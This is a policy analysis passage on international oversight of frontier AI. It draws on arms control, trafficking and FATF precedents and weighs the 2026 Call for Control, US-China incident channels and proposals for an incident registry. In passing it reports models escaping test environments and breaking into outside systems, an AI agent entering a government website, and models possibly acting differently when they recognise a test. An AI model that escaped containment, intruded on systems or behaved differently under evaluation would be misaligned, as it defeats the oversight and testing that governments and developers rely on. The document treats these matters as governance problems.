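States can punish a breach even when the treaty provides no penalty. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai notes, citing Downs and colleagues, that the expectation of punishment helped keep some US-Soviet arms control agreements in force without formal enforcement. For example, in 1983 the United States detected a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow one. The United States later refused to conclude a new strategic arms treaty while the radar remained, and in 1989 the Soviet Union agreed to dismantle it.

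Governments sometimes have reasons to respond quietly to what they learn. In 1989 a senior Soviet scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain and described the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme. Britain and the United States had strong evidence of a grave breach, but they complained to Soviet leaders in private, partly because they did not want to weaken Gorbachev or endanger other negotiations.

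Chayes and Chayes' theory fits the hospital model quite well. If A's institute has promised B its test results but sends nothing, it may be short of staff or unsure what it can safely share, and a phone call may solve the problem. Mutual restraint between rivals is much deeper cooperation because each side could gain a great deal by cheating, so Downs and colleagues' theory fits it better.

### How ratings affected laws on human trafficking

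Since 2001 the US State Department has published a yearly report that grades other governments on their efforts against human trafficking. A country in the lowest tier can lose some kinds of American aid, although the president can waive the penalty.

In *Politics by Number* (2015), the political scientists Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons tested whether the US State Department's annual report on human trafficking changed other countries' laws. Early editions left out many countries, which let them compare countries in the report with those not yet included. They estimated that, among countries without a law against trafficking, those in the report were more likely to pass one in a given year. A poor grade, in the form of a place on the report's "watch list", also raised the chance. Kelley and Simmons attribute this largely to social pressure, since governments dislike appearing near the bottom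 of a public comparison.

The State Department did not choose countries at random. A country where trafficking was attracting attention might have been more likely both to appear in the report and to pass a law regardless, and statistical controls can only partly correct for this. A new law also doesn't prove that fewer people became victims.

The grades in the State Department's human trafficking report depend on the interests of the government that awards them. In 2015 Reuters reported that senior American diplomats had overruled the department's own trafficking experts on 14 countries, including Malaysia, which was then negotiating a trade agreement with the United States. When the United States first graded itself, in 2010, it put itself in the top tier. The problem would be worse for a similar report on how well governments supervise AI developers, because the countries with the most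 expertise to write it are also home to the developers.

### The Financial Action Task Force and market pressure

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 set up in 1989, writes international standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Specialists from other countries review each government's laws and how well those laws work in practice. FATF publishes the results and puts countries with serious weaknesses on public lists. Countries on the "grey list" have agreed to fix their problems under closer monitoring. The "black list" is for countries that present a more serious risk. FATF's standards are not legally binding, and it cannot fine anyone.

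Julia Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, studied whether FATF's lists led countries to make terrorist financing a crime. By rule, countries that did badly on at least ten of FATF's 16 most important recommendations became candidates for listing. Morse found that listed countries were significantly more likely to pass the laws FATF wanted. For example, FATF publicly criticised Thailand in February 2012 for making too little progress, and Thailand had a law against terrorist financing within a year.

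Morse argues that banks did much of the enforcing. They treated a listed country as a greater risk and moved money elsewhere, which gave its government a reason to change the law. Other researchers disagree about how much money moves:

- Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold (2021), in a working paper for the International Monetary Fund, studied 89 emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017. They estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP.
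- Matthew Collin and colleagues (2016) used records of payments between banks. They found that grey-listed countries received up to 10% fewer cross-border payments but sent as many as before.
- Robert Kudrle (2009) found no consistent effect of earlier blacklists on banking investment in tax havens.

Countries on the lists often have other problems, such as corruption, that would drive investors away anyway, so the largest estimate may be too high. But governments may respond to the lists because they fear losing money, even if the actual loss turns out to be small.

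Like the trafficking report, FATF has been better at changing laws than at changing practice. Its own review in 2022 found that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36% in 2012, but that many were much weaker at using them. The lists also have little effect on governments that do not depend on foreign banks. North Korea, for example, has been on the black list for more than a decade.

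Market pressure would be harder to use over frontier AI than over finance. FATF's standards began with rich countries that had large banks, and its lists most affected poorer countries that needed those banks. With AI, the importing countries usually depend on the country whose oversight is in doubt. Suppose a safety requirement would cost country A's developer 3% of its revenue, and country B accounts for 0.5%. The developer would rather lose B's business than comply. But if 20 countries of B's size insisted together, they would account for 10% of its revenue, and the developer would do better to comply.

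The developer would also have to believe that these countries would stop buying, even though their hospitals would lose a useful product. Insurers could help by charging hospitals more to use a model that had failed an assessment. This would put pressure on the developer without a minister having to ban the model, and insurers would have their own money at stake.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

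Importing countries have begun to ask for some of this together. On 21 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission published a joint appeal. The text in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) makes three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to assess the risks.
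2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should build on existing bodies and explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

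The signatories came from Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. There were 22 names in all, including both Finland's president and its prime minister. Other counts differ, and the list remains open to more leaders. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later and noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. Most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, so the Call's supporters have direct authority over very few of the developers it is meant to control.

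The first request is weaker than the word "mandatory" suggests because it is addressed to companies, which can change their own testing protocols. It would have legal force only if governments wrote it into law, as some of the signatories could do for models sold in their own markets. Under the third request, states would meet if AI crossed a threshold, but the request does not specify who would decide that it had or what the meeting could do.

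In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026), who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, wants governments to go much further. He asks every country to license AI systems, make executives criminally liable for serious harm, and exclude companies that fail to meet basic safety requirements. B could exclude such companies without anyone else's consent, though this would have more effect if other importing countries did the same.

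Some signatories may not much want a new institution. Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission, but in October its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that the EU's AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. The Act may give European regulators the powers they need at home, but it does not give B any. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, did not sign, although Stanciuc reports that he wants to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency.

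### American and Chinese positions

The American government prefers to rely on voluntary measures for companies and to make decisions in Washington. Its accord with six companies has no formal enforcement mechanism, and Aguirre's institute reported that Donald Trump, in the week the Call appeared, rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

There are serious arguments for leaving control with the American government. It has legal authority over most of the leading developers and can act far more quickly than a UN body. It showed this in June, when it used export restrictions to make Anthropic withdraw two models. An international institution with access to unreleased models could also pass American secrets to China. But the American government's decisions reflect American interests. It has little reason to intervene if a model is safe enough for American hospitals but dangerous in another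 country's languages.

China presents the UN as the proper centre of AI governance. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, it asked countries that supply AI to others to respect the recipients' sovereignty and follow their laws. In July 2025 China also proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. It is not obvious how a separate organisation based in China would fit into a system centred on the UN.

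The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, has developed the UN-centred approach in more detail. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh led its study, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), with contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and universities in several countries. They argue that different national rules are fragmenting AI governance, and that no country can contain the risks alone. They also criticise export controls and "technological blockades", which they say have failed to stop AI from spreading and have made countries less willing to cooperate. Their framework is meant to give developing countries a fair share of AI's benefits as well as protection from its risks.

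The study cites the rise in recorded AI incidents, from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024, as one sign of urgency. The figures come from an OECD monitor that relies on news reports, so part of the increase is probably due to greater press attention.

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's approach would appeal to B, which would have a seat at the UN but none in Washington. However, a UN-centred system could be unable to enforce anything. The World Internet Conference's 2026 study advised countries to begin by exchanging methods and running joint tests. That advice is close to Chayes and Chayes' view, and such a system may be the only kind that both China and most developing countries would accept at first.

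China's government is also reluctant to slow its own developers. Its foreign ministry dismissed American technology leaders' appeals to pace AI development as "fear-mongering", according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. Both governments therefore resist outside limits on their companies, although China is much more willing to discuss AI at the UN.

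### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments have discussed AI with each other mainly through their trade officials. On 20 September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of national security incidents involving AI. The Business Times reports that export controls were not on the agenda. China's commerce ministry later described the discussion as the two countries' first AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Using the trade mechanism gives the talks a regular schedule, but a tariff dispute could interrupt them.

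Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later that week. According to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The Chinese foreign ministry's account was similar, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, but used the term "AI" where the Americans wrote "super intelligence".

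By 10 November Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) pointed out that he did not say that day whether the incident channel was working. The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI should not act autonomously in major military actions, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the two sides announced no major breakthrough.

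The incident channel is shallow cooperation in Downs and colleagues' sense, which makes it more likely to last. Neither country wants to mistake an accident for an attack, so both would use the channel honestly after a real accident, even without the threat of punishment. Its problems are the ones Chayes and Chayes would expect. Stephen Wu, an investment fund manager, told AFP that the channel's value depends on how the text defines an incident and who staffs each end. A stolen model, an intrusion by an AI agent and a market crash could all count as incidents.

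A message by itself would also be weak evidence. Suppose AI agents from country A disrupt country B's power grid, and B thinks an accident and an attack are equally likely. Country A then says it was an accident. If A would say this after 95% of accidents and 80% of attacks, B's estimate of the probability that it was an accident rises only from 0.5 to 0.54. If A also supplies activity logs that it could convincingly fake after only 20% of attacks, the estimate rises to about 0.83. The two governments would therefore benefit from agreeing in advance what records each would send and how the other could check them.

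Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The talks could still help with testing. If each side showed the other how it tests models, their engineers would start to learn which results both governments could trust. But neither government has announced what it would do if a model did badly on a test.

### The scientists' letter and proposals for an international body

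On 13 October 2026, more than 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter asking for an international body to oversee how developers contain AI systems. The letter followed incidents that summer in which models escaped their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (Riehl, 2026) reports that the body would standardise containment and keep a record of failures. Developers would have to report every security incident in which containment failed, and these reports would eventually be made public.

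According to CNA, the signatories came from 34 countries and considered voluntary commitments inadequate. They also wanted developers to keep frontier models disconnected from outside networks at first, under independent oversight. Developers could start immediately, while governments worked out more formal rules.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He has argued that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures and are not evidence of an existential risk. That may be right, but it is a weak argument against the proposed body, because a shared record of incidents would be useful whatever their cause. Aviation authorities, for example, investigate engineering failures so that other companies can avoid repeating them.

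Incident reports would also avoid some of the difficulties of testing. Investigators would examine something a model had already done in a real system, so they would not have to guess whether it had behaved differently because it recognised a test. But developers would have to notice their own failures and admit them, and a developer might look less hard for incidents if the body published names immediately. Delaying publication would reduce that temptation, though B might meanwhile keep using a product with a known fault.

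Others have proposed bodies with different powers:

- The 2024 statement from the Venice meeting of Chinese and Western scientists asked for global funds to support research on safety and verification, as Fortune (2024) reported. Governments, philanthropists and companies would pay for them.
- Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wants an international standards body to help set protocols for new models. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Satya Nadella support the idea, according to 6abc's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*.
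- Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has suggested a "technology stability board", which Riehl says would regulate testing, evaluation and release as well as receive incident reports.

Solomon's board would come closest to an international regulator, because it could affect whether a model reaches the market. It would also require the most from the United States and China, which would have to let foreigners influence decisions about their most valuable companies. The scientists' registry would require less and would probably be easier to establish.

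### Who responds to a bad finding, and who is left out

The plans often use the same words, such as "testing", "transparency" and "human control", but would lead to very different decisions after a failed test or a serious incident.

| Plan | Who triggers a response? | What is the response? | What happens to a state outside the arrangement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control | Unsettled; a new institution might monitor capability thresholds | A meeting of states | It could gain access to expertise and incident reports |
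| American approach | The company's board, or the American government | The company fixes the problem, or the government restricts the model | It may lose access to a model without being consulted |
| China's UN-centred approach | National authorities, with coordination through the UN | National measures and international cooperation | Nearly every state has a seat, but no guaranteed protection |
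| US-China incident channel | The government that decides to report | An exchange of messages | It has no right to a warning |
| Scientists' letter | The developer, by reporting a containment failure | A record that eventually becomes public | It can read the record and change what it buys |

It matters what triggers a review, because governments and companies often prefer not to act. Under the American accord, directors would have to decide whether a safety problem justified delaying a profitable product. In the US-China channel, officials would have to decide whether to admit an embarrassing accident to a rival. FATF reduced this discretion by making a certain number of poor ratings enough to open a review. A similar rule for AI might require an independent investigation whenever an AI agent entered an outside system without permission. Officials could not easily prevent the investigation,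 though they could still soften its conclusion.

States outside an arrangement can be harmed whether or not the governments inside it act. The US-China channel would not have obliged anyone to warn Australia that an OpenAI agent had entered one of its government websites. When the American government acted against Anthropic's models in June, foreign customers lost access to them for almost three weeks. If one of those models had been running B's hospital system, B would have had to deal with the consequences of a decision it had no part in.

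B can plan its response to a bad result before it gets one. It could write into its contract that hospitals will stop using the model within a week if it misses a serious allergy in more than one summary in 10,000, and resume only after B's doctors have checked a fix. The developer would then know that a bad result would cost it money. To make the threat believable, B would need a fallback, such as an older model that it runs on its own machines and enough staff to write summaries by hand for a few weeks. The fallback would also protect patients if A's government withdrew the model.
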